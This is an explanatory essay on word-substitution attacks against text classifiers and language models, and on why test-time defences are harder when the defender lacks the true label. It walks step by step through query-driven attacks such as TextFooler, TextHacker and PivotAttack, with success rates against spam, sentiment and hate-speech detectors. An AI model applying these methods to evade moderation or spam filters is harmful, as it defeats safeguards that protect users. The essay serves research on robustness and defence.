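# Why defending a text classifier is harder than attacking it when the defender cannot see the output label

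## Text classifiers, word-substitution attacks and defences that act on the input

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Mail providers use classifiers to filter out spam, and companies use them to sort customer reviews into positive and negative. Other classifiers file news articles by topic or search social media for hate speech, rumours and extremist material. Most are neural networks trained on labelled examples, and they do well on ordinary text. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained DistilBERT, a compact version of Google's language model BERT, on most of a public collection of 5,574 text messages. The resulting spam filter labelled 98.75% of the held-out messages correctly.

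A text's true label is the class a competent human reader would give it, and its predicted label is the class the classifier outputs. The classifier usually computes a confidence score (a probability) for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Some services return the scores to the user, while others return only the predicted label.

An adversarial text is one that somebody has altered so that a classifier mislabels it but a human reader would still give it the original label. The alteration can be to characters, words or whole sentences. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, give an example in which a user swaps Latin letters for lookalikes from other alphabets, and a hate-speech detector then fails to flag the post. A spelling checker can undo much of this. Word substitution is harder to undo, because every word in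 the altered text is an ordinary dictionary word, and it is the attack that matters most in what follows. The change can be tiny. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, took the sentence "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", which BERT correctly labelled negative, and changed "film" to "films", after which BERT labelled it positive. Large language models have the same weakness. In an example from *CluCERT* (2025), replacing "thoughtful" with "polite" is enough to flip the sentiment that such a model assigns to a text.

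Arbitrary edits rarely have this much effect. Hummel and colleagues also tried a preset series of changes on spam messages, such as replacing the letter o with a zero, inserting stray spaces and adding a courteous closing phrase, and the classifier still labelled every message they show as spam. Wang and Wang (2020), in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, compared random synonyms with chosen ones. Their classifier for film reviews was 88.8% accurate on unaltered text and 80.6% accurate when words were replaced with random synonyms. PWWS, an attack that picks words and synonyms by their effect on the classifier's scores, reduced accuracy to 26.3%. Most of the damage therefore comes from the search for the right words rather than from substitution itself.

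### A toy classifier and an attacked review

This example uses a classifier small enough to work through by hand, with invented weights. It has a list of weighted words, adds up the weights of those that appear in a film review, and labels the review "positive" if the total is above zero and "negative" otherwise. Words not on the list add nothing to the total.

| Review | Weights | Total | Confidence in "positive" | Predicted label |
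|---|---|---|---|---|
| A brilliant and warm film, sharp in places but slow | +1.5, +0.8, +0.5, −0.7 | +2.1 | 89% | positive |
| A brainy and warm film, sharp in places but slow | +0.1, +0.8, +0.5, −0.7 | +0.7 | 67% | positive |
| A brainy and cosy film, sharp in places but slow | +0.1, −0.4, +0.5, −0.7 | −0.5 | 38% | negative |

The attacker first replaces "brilliant" with "brainy", which lowers the total from +2.1 to +0.7, still positive. The attacker then replaces "warm" with "cosy", which lowers the total to −0.5 and flips the label. The confidence column comes from the logistic formula, 1/(1 + e^(−total)), which turns any total into a probability.

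The first of the two swaps, brilliant → brainy, is real. Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, list it among the substitutions that push a sentiment classifier from positive to negative. A plausible reason is that "brilliant" appears in many glowing reviews and "brainy" in hardly any, so the classifier has learned little about "brainy". The toy makes an important simplification by adding up fixed word weights, whereas in a neural network the effect of a word depends on the words around it. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, argue that a successful attack usually needs several substitutions that work together.

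### Three conditions on an attack

Write x for the original text and x′ for the altered one, f for the classifier's label and H for the label a human reader would give. Enhos and colleagues require three things of an adversarial text:

- f(x′) ≠ f(x): the classifier changes its answer.
- H(x′) = H(x): the human reader does not.
- Sim(x′, x) ≥ ε: the two texts are at least as similar as some threshold ε.

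A program can compute Sim, typically by using a sentence encoder to turn each text into a vector and then measuring the angle between the two vectors. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, a benchmark of defences, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) set ε at 0.84 and wrote the first condition slightly differently, as f(x′) ≠ y, where y is the true label. The two versions agree whenever the classifier labelled the original text correctly. Only those texts are worth attacking because, as Chai and colleagues point out, somebody whose harmful post already gets past the detector has no reason to reword it.

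The film review meets the first condition by arithmetic and the second by judgement, since most readers would still call it favourable even though "brainy and cosy" is fainter praise than "brilliant and warm". Many experimenters also limit the share of words an attacker may change. The toy attack changes two words in ten, which is within the 30% limit that Li and colleagues set for short news items (44 words on average) but over the 10% limit they set for long film reviews (208 words on average).

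The second condition causes most of the trouble in practice. An attack program has no human reader to consult, so it relies on the similarity score, which is a loose substitute for human judgement. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the changes made by two well-known attacks preserved the meaning of a passage. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the researchers' proposed pass mark of 4. In one failure, TextFooler changed a "riveting" film to a "baffling" one. When the researchers tightened the similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar checker, TextFooler's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. According to *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022), four widely used ways of choosing substitutes all produce a large share of words that make the sentence ungrammatical or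 change its meaning.

Newer attacks do better, at least on long texts. Enhos and colleagues had five English teachers label 100 attacked film reviews, and on average the teachers gave 95.6 of them the original label, though they also called the writing "clunky". Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, ran a similar check with ten volunteers and got 90.6% on long reviews but only 70.4% on short ones, about twenty words each. In a twenty-word review one adjective may carry most of the opinion, and there is little left to correct the impression if it goes. (Some of the shortfall probably has nothing to do with the attack. GPT-4o, which Guo and colleagues used as an automatic judge, labelled only 91.5% of the unaltered short reviews correctly.)

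If an attack's new wording would change a reader's mind, the true label of the text has changed too. The classifier's new answer is then right, and a defence that restores the old label introduces a mistake. Most experiments count some of these cases as successful attacks, and I expect their share to be largest for short texts and older attacks. Classifiers are still vulnerable, though. Using at most 50 queries per short review, Guo and colleagues flipped the answers of two open language models, LLaMA 2 on 90% of the reviews and Vicuna on 97%, and those of a GPT-4o model on 72%. All three models are now old.

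### Where a defence can act

A training-time defence changes the classifier before anyone uses it. The best-known method is adversarial training, in which the developer generates altered inputs, labels them correctly and trains the classifier on them. A test-time defence leaves the classifier unchanged and acts during use, on either the incoming text or the classifier's answer. A simple example is correcting the spelling of every message before classifying it. Other test-time defences detect signs of tampering, replace suspicious words, or classify several rewordings of the same text and combine the answers.

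Chai and colleagues call the two families active and passive, and consider the passive one weaker. They think it copes with misspellings and rare synonyms but not with common synonyms or rewritten sentences, and that an attacker who knows which pattern it detects can avoid that pattern. The case for test-time defences is largely practical. Zhu and colleagues note that robust training takes a lot of resources and can reduce accuracy on ordinary text, and that the parameters of commercial models are proprietary. A company that rents a classifier over the internet cannot retrain it but can filter the text sent to it. Some methods belong to both families. Wang and Wang, for example, replace random words with synonyms both while training the classifier and in every text it later receives.

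*S-GBT* (2026) defines the ideal result for either family exactly, in the case of synonym attacks. S(x) is the set of all texts made by keeping each word of x or replacing it with a permitted synonym. The classifier f is certifiably robust at x, whose correct label is y, if f(x′) = f(x) = y for every x′ in S(x), meaning that no combination of synonyms changes the correct answer. Checking every combination individually is infeasible for all but the shortest texts. If each word of a twenty-word review has four synonyms, the set contains 5^20 texts, about 95 trillion.

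A test-time defence can also succeed either by restoring the text, which means recovering the original words, or only by recovering the label, which means getting the true label out of the classifier by any route. In the toy example, putting "warm" back in place of "cosy" raises the total from −0.5 to +0.7, so the answer is "positive" again even though "brainy" is still there. This recovers the label without fully restoring the text, which is enough for the operator of a spam filter or a review sorter.

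### Four measures

Experiments on attack and defence mostly report the same four numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered texts the classifier gets right. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts it still gets right after the attacker has tried to alter each one, counting texts it got wrong from the start as errors. Attack success rate is the share of initially correct texts that the attacker manages to flip. The number of queries is the average number of times per text that the attacker submits a version to the classifier and reads the answer.

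Li and colleagues tested an undefended BERT classifier that sorted news items from the AG News collection into four topics. Its accuracy fell from 94.5% on clean text to 19.1% under TextFooler, which needed 317 queries per item. At those rates, the classifier would label 945 of 1,000 items correctly before the attack and 191 after it, so the attack would succeed on 754 of the 945, or 79.8%. The published success rate is 79.6%. The difference presumably arises because they measured clean accuracy on the full test set and the other figures on a random 1,000 items.

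A defence has to be judged on clean accuracy and accuracy under attack together, since in most uses the great majority of incoming texts are not attacks. In the same benchmark, a form of adversarial training called FreeLB++ raised accuracy under TextFooler to 51.5% and clean accuracy to 95.1%. RanMASK, which hides random words and combines the answers over many such versions of the text, raised accuracy under attack to 37.9% but lowered clean accuracy to 91.7%. That drop means nearly three extra mistakes in every hundred ordinary news items, even if no one ever attacks the classifier.

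The number of queries matters because queries cost money and can expose the attacker, since an account that sends hundreds of near-identical texts looks odd. Enhos and colleagues measured over 100,000 queries per film review for one search method, about 1,440 for PWWS and 27.49 for their own attack, which uses a list of substitutions prepared in advance.

Success rates from different experiments are hard to compare. Enhos and colleagues report 99.01% for TextFooler against BERT on film reviews from the Internet Movie Database, while Li and colleagues report 88.8% for the same attack on the same kind of review. The two teams trained their classifiers differently, and Li and colleagues capped the changes at 10% of the words, whereas TextFooler changed 14% on average in Enhos and colleagues' experiment. Results for a defence also depend on what the attacker targeted. Adversarial texts made against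 the undefended classifier are easier to withstand than attacks by someone who can query the classifier and the defence together.

### The question

The attacker watched the film review's total go from +2.1 to +0.7 to −0.5, and knew from the change of sign that the attack had worked. The operator of the classifier sees only the final sentence, "A brainy and cosy film, sharp in places but slow", and the classifier's answer, "negative". Many honest reviews look like that, so nothing marks the sentence as altered. Even an operator who suspects tampering does not know how many words were replaced and cannot confirm that a repair has restored the right label. The survey *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019) already stated that "defense is more difficult than attack", though the missing label may explain only part of that difficulty.

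## What the attacker and the defender each know

The statement that a defender "cannot see the label" can mean any of four things:

- The defender does not know the true label of the incoming text.
- The defender does not see the predicted label, because the classifier belongs to another company and its answer goes elsewhere.
- The defender sees the predicted label but no confidence scores.
- The defender does not know whether anybody altered the text, or which words, or how many.

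A defender at test time never has the true label, since an operator who already had it would not need a classifier. Human moderators could supply it by reading the text, but they can read only a small part of what a spam filter or a review site receives.

A defender can be effective without seeing the predicted label. In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) describe ATINTER, a program that rewrites each text before the classifier receives it, without seeing the classifier's predicted label. They built it partly for classifiers that customers can reach only over the internet. On sentences from film reviews, ATINTER beat the best earlier defence by more than 4% in accuracy against attacks, and it reduced accuracy on clean text by 0.5%, compared with 2.5% for that defence. It had already learned what attackers do from pairs of altered and original sentences.

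Confidence scores help an attacker more than a defender. When the toy attacker replaced "brilliant" with "brainy", the label stayed "positive" but the confidence dropped from 89% to 67%, so only somebody who could see the confidence would have known to keep the swap. A defender who is undoing edits can also see the confidence rise, but higher confidence in "positive" is progress only if the review really is positive.

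The defender lacks two separate pieces of information, the attacker's edits and the true label, and either one would be enough to correct the classifier's answer. A defender who knew which words the attacker had replaced could restore the originals and run the classifier as usual, without knowing the true label. If the classifier has only two classes, knowing that an attack had succeeded would also be enough, because the true label would have to be the one the classifier didn't choose.

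| Information | Attacker | Operator of the classifier | Company that filters text for someone else's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | Yes | No | No |
| True label | Yes, for the original text | No | No |
| Which words changed | Yes | No | No |
| Predicted label | If the service answers queries | Yes | If the service returns it |
| Confidence scores | If the service returns them | Yes | If the service returns them |
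| Internal weights of the classifier | Rarely | Yes | Rarely |
| The other side's method | Sometimes | Sometimes, from past attacks | Sometimes, from past attacks |

The attacker knows the history of the text, while the defender knows more about the classifier. With access to the weights, a defender can calculate which small change to an input would alter the classifier's answer, whereas an outside attacker usually has to find such changes by trial and error. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) uses this advantage.

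### The argument

The case for an asymmetry based on the missing label has three premises and a conclusion, which also serves as the premise for most criticism of test-time defences:

1. The attacker starts from a text whose true label the attacker knows.
2. The attacker can test the goal of the attack, a predicted label that differs from the true label, by submitting the altered text and reading the answer.
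3. The defender's goal is a predicted label that equals the true label, and the defender cannot test this without knowing the true label.
4. So the attacker can fit the edits to each text, while the defender must fix a policy in advance.

Here y is again the true label, and T(x′) is the altered text x′ after the defender's repair. The attacker wants f(x′) ≠ y, and the defender wants f(T(x′)) = y. Gupta and colleagues write the two goals in almost this form, with the true label in both. The defender can compute f(T(x′)) for as many repairs as time allows, but has no y to compare the results with.

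A defender who could check whether a proposed label was right would not need to repair the text, because they could find the true label and report it. One check would be enough with two classes, and three would always be enough with the four topics of the AG News collection, since each wrong guess rules out a topic. The attacker's feedback is much less informative. Learning that the classifier still labels an altered review correctly does not tell the attacker which word to change next, and the search can take hundreds of queries.

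### The same repair on an attacked review and an honest one

Suppose the operator of the toy classifier has heard that attackers replace "brilliant" with "brainy", and considers changing every "brainy" back to "brilliant". One of the reviews below is the attacked review from the previous section. The other is an unaltered negative review, in which "brainy" has a weight of +0.1, "flat" −0.5 and "slow" −0.7.

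| Review as received | True label | Total as received | Total after brainy → brilliant | Effect of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A brainy and cosy film, sharp in places but slow | positive | −0.5 (negative) | +0.9 (positive) | corrects an error |
| A brainy film, flat in places and slow | negative | −1.1 (negative) | +0.3 (positive) | creates an error |

In both cases the operator sees "negative" turn into "positive". Confidence in "positive" rises from 38% to 71% for the attacked review and from 25% to 57% for the honest one. The operator cannot tell from either change whether the repair was right.

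How well a fixed policy works therefore depends on how common attacks are. Suppose attackers wrote 5 of every 100 reviews that contain "brainy" and are classified as negative, and that replacing "brainy" with "brilliant" flips the label of all 100, as it does for these two. Replacing the word everywhere would correct 5 labels and spoil 95, so the operator would do better to leave all the reviews unchanged. Replacing it everywhere is the better policy only when attacks make up more than half of such reviews.

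A real classifier is probably easier for the operator to defend than this one. Enhos and colleagues found that reversing a swap which turns positive reviews negative does not usually give a swap that works well on negative reviews. One of their examples is "brainy" to "brilliant". The toy classifier gives each word a fixed weight, so every reversal has its full effect in any sentence. The honest review shows that a repair can do harm, but not how often that happens in practice.

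### Older explanations of why defence is hard

Researchers have long said that defending is harder than attacking, mostly for reasons unrelated to the true label. *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (2017), a paper on images, described adversarial examples as an "asymmetric challenge" for attackers and defenders. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018), a survey, gave several reasons. There was no good theoretical model of how attackers craft their examples, so it was hard to argue that a defence would rule out any set of them. Making a model robust could also change its purpose, and a defence that blocked one kind of attack often left another open to an attacker who knew how the defence worked.

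In *A survey on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Text* (later revised as *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*), Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) attributed much of the difficulty of both attack and defence to problems with evaluation. They wrote that there was no convincing benchmark, that an attack that did well in one setting could fail in another, and that new defences were soon defeated by attacks the designers had not foreseen. They also thought the field needed more rigorous theory.

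Only the point about unforeseen attacks comes close to the argument above, since in both the defender commits to a method before the attacker moves. The lack of a benchmark was a temporary problem, which the 2021 comparison *Searching for an Effective Defender* has since partly solved. Defence had also received very little attention. Of the 47 papers on text that Wang and colleagues collected, 43 were about attacks, three dealt with testing and verification, and one specialised in defence. Some of the gap between attack and defence in 2019 may have existed because less research had been done on defence.

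More recent authors stress that an attacker needs to succeed only once. *DiffuseDef* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) notes that an attacker can keep generating new versions of a text, while a robust classifier has to answer correctly every time within the permitted number of queries. In its experiments, TextFooler averaged 348 queries per news item against the undefended BERT classifier. If each query were an independent attempt with a 1% chance of success, the attacker would win about 97% of the time. This figure is only an illustration, because real queries are not independent and many only measure how much a word matters. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) describes a similar imbalance between attack and defence papers. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, but reviewers expect a defence to hold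 up across many models, datasets and adaptive attackers.

This advantage is separate from the missing label, since an attacker limited to one attempt per text would lose the advantage but still know the true label. Accuracy under attack reflects both effects because it counts a text as lost if any attempt succeeds. A low figure for a defence is therefore weak evidence that the missing label caused it.

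### Objections

Under Premise 1, the attacker knows the true label. In experiments this label often comes from the dataset. *BufferSearch* (2023), for instance, describes an attack program that takes the true label as an input. Other attacks use the classifier's output instead. Enhos and colleagues' attack first queries the classifier for the label of the original text, and *SEP-Attack* (2026) defines success as any output that differs from the classifier's original one. If the original output was wrong, such an attack can count as a success even when it corrects the classifier's error. That hardly matters to a spammer, who already knows the message is spam. The more serious objection to the premise is that the attacker knows the true label of only the original text. Substitutions can change that label, as some did in Guo and colleagues' short reviews, and the attacker then doesn't know the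 true label of the altered text (see "How the attacker uses the classifier's answers to decide when to stop").

The objection to premise 2 is that many attackers cannot test anything on the real target, because it limits queries or does not show its answer. These attackers can use surrogates, which are other classifiers that they control. *SEP-Attack* describes a method that uses several surrogates to prepare a set of altered texts, and it counts the attack as successful if any text in the set fools the target. Knowing the true label still helps the attacker, who can check whether an altered text makes each surrogate give a wrong label. A defender with a dozen spare classifiers could not run a comparable test without knowing the true label.

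A text that fools a surrogate may still fail against the target. Wang and colleagues submitted adversarial texts from earlier papers to ParallelDots, a commercial text-analysis service, and it classified most of them correctly. That test was several years ago, and the texts were not designed to transfer to that service, so newer methods may do better. Without the target's outputs, the attacker also has to choose the edits in advance. The same section covers what attackers can do with labels alone, and "When the attacker can query the defended system" covers attackers who can test against the defence itself.

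For images and audio, Morimoto and colleagues found a way around part of premise 3, which looks like the safest premise. Their method assumes that every input it receives is adversarial, so the classifier's current label must be wrong. The program changes the input step by step to lower the classifier's confidence in that label, and stops when the label changes. This stopping rule doesn't require knowing the true label. With many classes, the new label could also be wrong, but attackers try to keep their changes small, so an attacked image often sits just across the border from its original class. The researchers expected the method to have more trouble with attacks that end far from the border or push the input towards a class the classifier had rated unlikely.

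Applied to the two film reviews, the rule would correct the classifier's answer on the attacked one but make its answer on the honest one wrong. With only two classes, the defender could reverse the answer instead of editing the text. The premise still holds, but the defender needs to know only whether an attack succeeded, rather than the true label, as the premise suggests. "Using the classifier's own prediction in place of the true label" examines substitutes for the true label, and "Deciding whether a text has been attacked" examines whether the defender can find out if an attack succeeded.

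The conclusion, numbered 4, is the easiest to overstate, because a policy fixed in advance can still make more edits to some texts than to others. Gupta and colleagues trained ATINTER to turn altered sentences back into the originals and to return unaltered sentences unchanged. Its rules are fixed before a text arrives, but how much it rewrites depends on the text.

*ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) goes further in adjusting the repair, again for images. It addresses the problem that a defender knows neither whether somebody attacked an image nor how strongly. The program adds weak noise and then strong noise to the image, and measures how far each moves the classifier's internal representation of it. The relative increase from weak to strong, r, tends to be larger for more heavily attacked images. The program sets the strength of the correction at 0.03 + 0.042r, so an image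 whose representation moves twice as far under strong noise (r = 1) gets 0.072, and one whose representation moves four times as far (r = 3) gets 0.156. The program also measures how much the prediction changes when it slightly shifts or distorts the image. If the sum of this measure and r is below a threshold, it skips the correction.

Accuracy under attack stayed at about 60% while the researchers increased the attack strength sixteenfold. They had chosen the numbers in the formula by measuring accuracy on attacked images whose true labels they knew, which partly made up for not knowing the label of a new image. But the attacks were not designed to counter the defence, and text has no exact equivalent of adding a little noise to pixels.

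The same idea can be applied crudely to the toy classifier. A rule that restores "brilliant" only when the total is above −0.8 gets both reviews right, because the attacked review totals −0.5 and the honest one −1.1. An attacker who learned of the rule could keep swapping words until the total fell below −0.8. The defender can thus adapt the repair to each text, but only by using signs that the attacker may be able to change, and still cannot confirm that the repair worked. "Repairing a text with a fixed number of edits" covers what defenders lose when they do not adapt the repair at all.

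## How the attacker uses the classifier's answers to decide when to stop

In a typical word-substitution attack, the attacker uses changes in the classifier's confidence score to choose which words to replace and stops when the label changes.

### A greedy attack step by step

The best-known example is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) published in *Is BERT Really Robust?* It is a greedy attack, meaning that it settles on a substitute for one word before moving to the next and never reconsiders. Write F_y(x) for the confidence the classifier attaches to the true label y when it receives the text x. The program then works as follows:

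1. Submit the text once with each word deleted. The importance of a word w is the drop in confidence, F_y(x) − F_y(x without w). If the deletion alone flips the label, add the rise in confidence in the new label.
2. Take the most important word, skipping words such as "the" and "when", and look up as many as 50 words with similar meanings. Discard those that are a different part of speech or that lower the sentence's similarity score too much.
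3. Submit the text once with each remaining substitute.
4. If any substitute flips the label, stop and return the flipped text that is most similar to the original. Otherwise keep the substitute that lowers F_y the most and go back to step 2 with the next word.

The attack fails if it runs out of words to replace before the label changes. Some later attacks, including the one by Enhos and colleagues, add a fifth step that restores each original word in turn and leaves it there if the label stays wrong.

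The table below shows all five steps applied to the toy review, "A brilliant and warm film, sharp in places but slow". The attacker has three substitutes for each word. The new weights, again invented, are +0.9 for "bright", +0.7 for "clever", +0.6 for "tender" and +0.2 for "mild".

| Queries | Text submitted | Confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original review | 89% |
| 2–11 | The review with one word deleted | 65% without "brilliant", 79% without "warm", 83% without "sharp", 94% without "slow", 89% without any of the other six |
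| 12–14 | "brilliant" → "bright", "clever", "brainy" | 82%, 79%, 67% |
| 15–17 | "brainy" kept, and "warm" → "tender", "mild", "cosy" | 62%, 52%, 38% |
| 18–19 | "brilliant" put back, then "warm" put back instead | 71%, 67% |

The label flips at query 17. Putting either word back makes it "positive" again, so the attacker needs both substitutions and has used 19 queries to find them. (Query 19 repeats the text from query 14, so a program that stored its results would need only 18.)

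More than half of these queries only rank the words, but the ranking makes the search manageable. If each of the ten words can stay or take one of three substitutes, there are 4^10 possible texts, about a million. Before the undoing step, the greedy attack would submit at most 31 of them, plus the ten shortened versions. It can miss substitutions that work only in combination, which are possible in a neural network but not in the toy classifier.

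### Query counts on real classifiers

Jin and colleagues' attack on BERT used an average of 166 queries for film-review sentences of about 20 words, 357 for news items of 43 words and 1,134 for IMDb reviews of 215 words. It reduced accuracy on the IMDb reviews from 90.9% to 13.6%. Ranking the words takes about one query per word, so most of the queries on long reviews tested substitutes.

*Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) describes a way to rank words with fewer queries. The program first deletes whole sentences to find the most influential one, then searches for the most influential words inside it. On IMDb reviews, this cut the average number of queries for a successful attack on DistilBERT from 425 to 362, while the success rate fell from 99% to 98%. Against Llama 3, a much larger language model, the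 sentence-level versions saved no queries. The plain greedy attack needed 430 queries and succeeded 98% of the time.

Enhos and colleagues score word substitutions in advance so that their attack does not have to rank the words of each new text. They ran a modified TextFooler on reviews containing any of 200 frequent words and recorded which substitutions flipped labels. They scored a substitution higher if it had lowered the classifier's confidence a lot and had often flipped labels, and lower if it had changed the meaning. They made one list for positive reviews and another for negative reviews. When attacking a new review, the program queries the classifier once to choose a list, applies the highest-scoring substitutions one after another until the label flips, and then undoes those it did not need.

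They tested this on a BERT sentiment classifier that they had trained on 1,000 reviews, using 1,000 random examples from the IMDb test set.

| Attack | Method | Success rate | Average queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SememePSO | evolves a population of altered texts | 100.00% | 104,624 | 8.13% |
| PWWS | greedy, ranks words and synonyms together | 97.39% | 1,439 | 7.35% |
| TextFooler | greedy, as above | 99.01% | 107 | 14.06% |
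| E2A | learns in advance which words matter | 99.36% | 39.26 | 4.07% |
| Enhos and colleagues, list only | learns substitutions in advance | 98.51% | 29.11 | 5.43% |
| Enhos and colleagues, after 2,000 practice attacks | same, with updated scores | 99.70% | 27.49 | 5.35% |

SememePSO found a successful attack for every review, including those on which the greedy attacks failed, but it used about 3,800 times as many queries as the attack in the last row. The figure of 27.49 excludes the queries used to build the lists and run the practice attacks. If each practice attack took about 28 queries, spreading the 2,000 of them over the 1,000 test reviews would add about 56 queries per review. However, an attacker can do most of this preparation without querying the target. With lists built on a similar classifier and no practice attacks, the success rate was still 97.73%, with an average of 31.22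 queries on the target.

The average of 107 queries in the TextFooler row is hard to reconcile with the earlier counts, because an attack that deletes each word of a 215-word review in turn needs more queries than that. Enhos and colleagues probably shortened the reviews. They write that an attack typically replaces fewer than five words, and five words are 5.35% of a text of about 93 words. The saving relative to TextFooler could therefore differ on full-length reviews.

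The program tries at most 30 substitutions and then submits the highest-scoring combination whether or not the label has flipped. It normally stops much earlier. If each substitution takes one query to try and another to check whether it can be undone, an average of 27.49 queries corresponds to about 13 substitutions. The limit matters only for the hardest reviews; for the rest, the classifier's answer determines how many words the attacker changes.

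### When the classifier returns only labels

If the attacker of the toy review sees labels but no scores, each of the first 16 queries returns "positive". Deleting words therefore doesn't show the attacker which ones matter most, and replacing "brilliant" with "brainy" seems to have no effect. Of the 16 ways to keep or replace "brilliant" and "warm", only using "brainy" and "cosy" together flips the label, and the earlier answers don't help the attacker find that pair.

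Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) dealt with this problem in *TextHacker* by searching in the opposite direction. An attacker learns more from editing an adversarial text than an ordinary one, because the edits change the label more often. Their program first replaces many words at random until the label flips. It then picks a few of the replaced words and either restores the originals or tries other synonyms, and accepts the new text only if the label is still wrong. It also keeps a table of which words seem to matter. For example, if restoring "warm" makes the toy review "positive" again, the attacker learns from the label alone that this substitution was necessary.

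The attack also no longer ends at the first wrong label, because the text at that point has far too many altered words. The program keeps reducing their number until it runs out of queries. With 2,000 queries per text, TextHacker succeeded on 81.5% of IMDb reviews against BERT and changed 3.4% of the words. Two attacks that could see the scores but searched less efficiently succeeded on 50.9% and 60.3% with the same number of queries. TextHacker also fooled Amazon's commercial sentiment service on 15 of 20 reviews.

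*PivotAttack*, by Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), starts from the original text again but gets more information from each label. It looks for a small set of words, the pivot set S, that is enough to hold the label in place. The program keeps the words in S, blanks out others at random and checks the label of the result. The quantity it estimates is

p_S = the probability that f(z) = f(x),

where z is a random blanked-out version of x that still contains every word in S. The program adds words to S until p_S is probably above a threshold, which Liang and colleagues set at 0.85, and then replaces the words in S with synonyms. To save queries, it gives more trials to the sets whose ranking is still in doubt.

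In the toy review, "brilliant" and "warm" are the only words that each guarantee the label "positive" when kept, whichever other words the attacker blanks out. The lowest possible total is 1.5 − 0.7 = +0.8 if the attacker keeps "brilliant" and +0.1 if the attacker keeps "warm". The method can therefore identify the same two words as the greedy attack without seeing a score.

Limited to 100 queries per text, PivotAttack succeeded against BERT on 47.5% of short film reviews (18 words on average) and 9.7% of Yelp reviews (133 words). TextHacker succeeded on 38.5% and 7.4%. Against Qwen2.5, a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters that the researchers had trained for the task, PivotAttack succeeded on 32.1% and 3.9%. Finding the pivot set helps less than the method's design suggests. When Liang and colleagues chose it at random in attacks on an older type of network, success on the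 short reviews fell only from 50.6% to 46%.

The number of queries matters much more on long texts. Yu and colleagues reported 63.2% for TextHacker on Yelp reviews with 2,000 queries, while Liang and colleagues measured 7.4% with 100. The two teams used different settings, but a gap that large suggests that hiding the scores mostly makes an attack slower. The section "When the attacker can query the defended system" covers how far an operator can exploit this by limiting queries.

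### The value of choosing after seeing the answers

All the attackers described so far receive feedback, so comparing them does not show how much feedback helps. *Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026) compares attackers who use one fixed edit with attackers who can pick the best of several for each text. The target is Laya, an open model that takes a text, a question and a list of named options, and returns a probability for each option. Khan and P applied 81 fixed edits to 566 items whose texts and labels a language model had written. Many of the edits insert material that pushes the model towards a wrong option chosen by the attacker, and others change how the characters are encoded, but none are word substitutions.

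The researchers placed a sanitiser, a program that removes suspicious material, in front of a version of Laya they had trained further. They wrote the sanitiser (described in "Reversing edits from a known list of attacks") using only 18 of the edits and finalised its code before they had any results for the held-out ones. They then measured how often 34 held-out edits made the attacker's option win, counting only items that the model answers correctly without the sanitiser or any attack.

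A single held-out edit succeeded on 18.1% of items on average. When the attacker could try all 34 edits on each item and keep whichever worked, the success rate was 84.2%. This attacker only needs to know whether the chosen option ranked first, not the true label, and can stop as soon as that happens.

A simple calculation gives a benchmark for this increase. If one try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If n tries are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability

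1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.181 and n = 34, this is 1 − 0.819^34, or about 99.9%. The table compares the formula's results with the measured rates. The last column comes from a second calculation, explained below the table.

| Edits tried per item | Measured success | Independent tries | Two kinds of item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.1% | 18.1% | 18.0% |
| 5 | 48.6% | 63.2% | 50.3% |
| 10 | 60.1% | 86.4% | 62.2% |
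| 34 | 84.2% | 99.9% | 82.2% |

The measured rates are lower because the tries are correlated, so if one edit fails on an item, others are likely to fail on it too. Suppose that each edit has a 33% chance of success on half of the items and a 3% chance on the other half, which keeps the average at 18%. After 34 tries, about 36% of the resistant half has survived every edit, so the overall success rate is 82.2%. Real items surely vary more gradually, but this simple split comes within about two percentage points of each measurement. Differences in strength between the edits cannot explain the shortfall, because for a given average success rate, independent tries are less likely to all fail when their individual rates are unequal.

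Those differences affect how to interpret the jump from 18% to 84%, because an attacker limited to one edit would not choose it at random. Without the sanitiser, the average edit succeeded on 23.2% of items, the strongest single edit on 60.6%, and the best of the 34 edits for each item on 87.0%. Feedback on the current text would therefore add about 26 points for an attacker who had learned from earlier texts which edit was strongest, compared with 64 for one who chose at random. The result comes from one model and synthetic texts, and substitution attacks could behave differently.

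A defender could also prepare 34 repairs of the same text, but without the true label could not tell which of them had worked.

### Why attacked texts end up close to the decision boundary

The decision boundary separates the texts that a classifier assigns to one class from those it assigns to another. For the toy classifier, the boundary is a total of zero. The original review was well above it at +2.1, and the attacked one is just below it at −0.5. Because the attacker stops at the first version that crosses the boundary, the final text cannot be further past it than the last substitution moved the total, which was 1.2 in this case. Undoing needless substitutions brings a text closer still, as does a label-only search like TextHacker's that keeps reducing the number of altered words.

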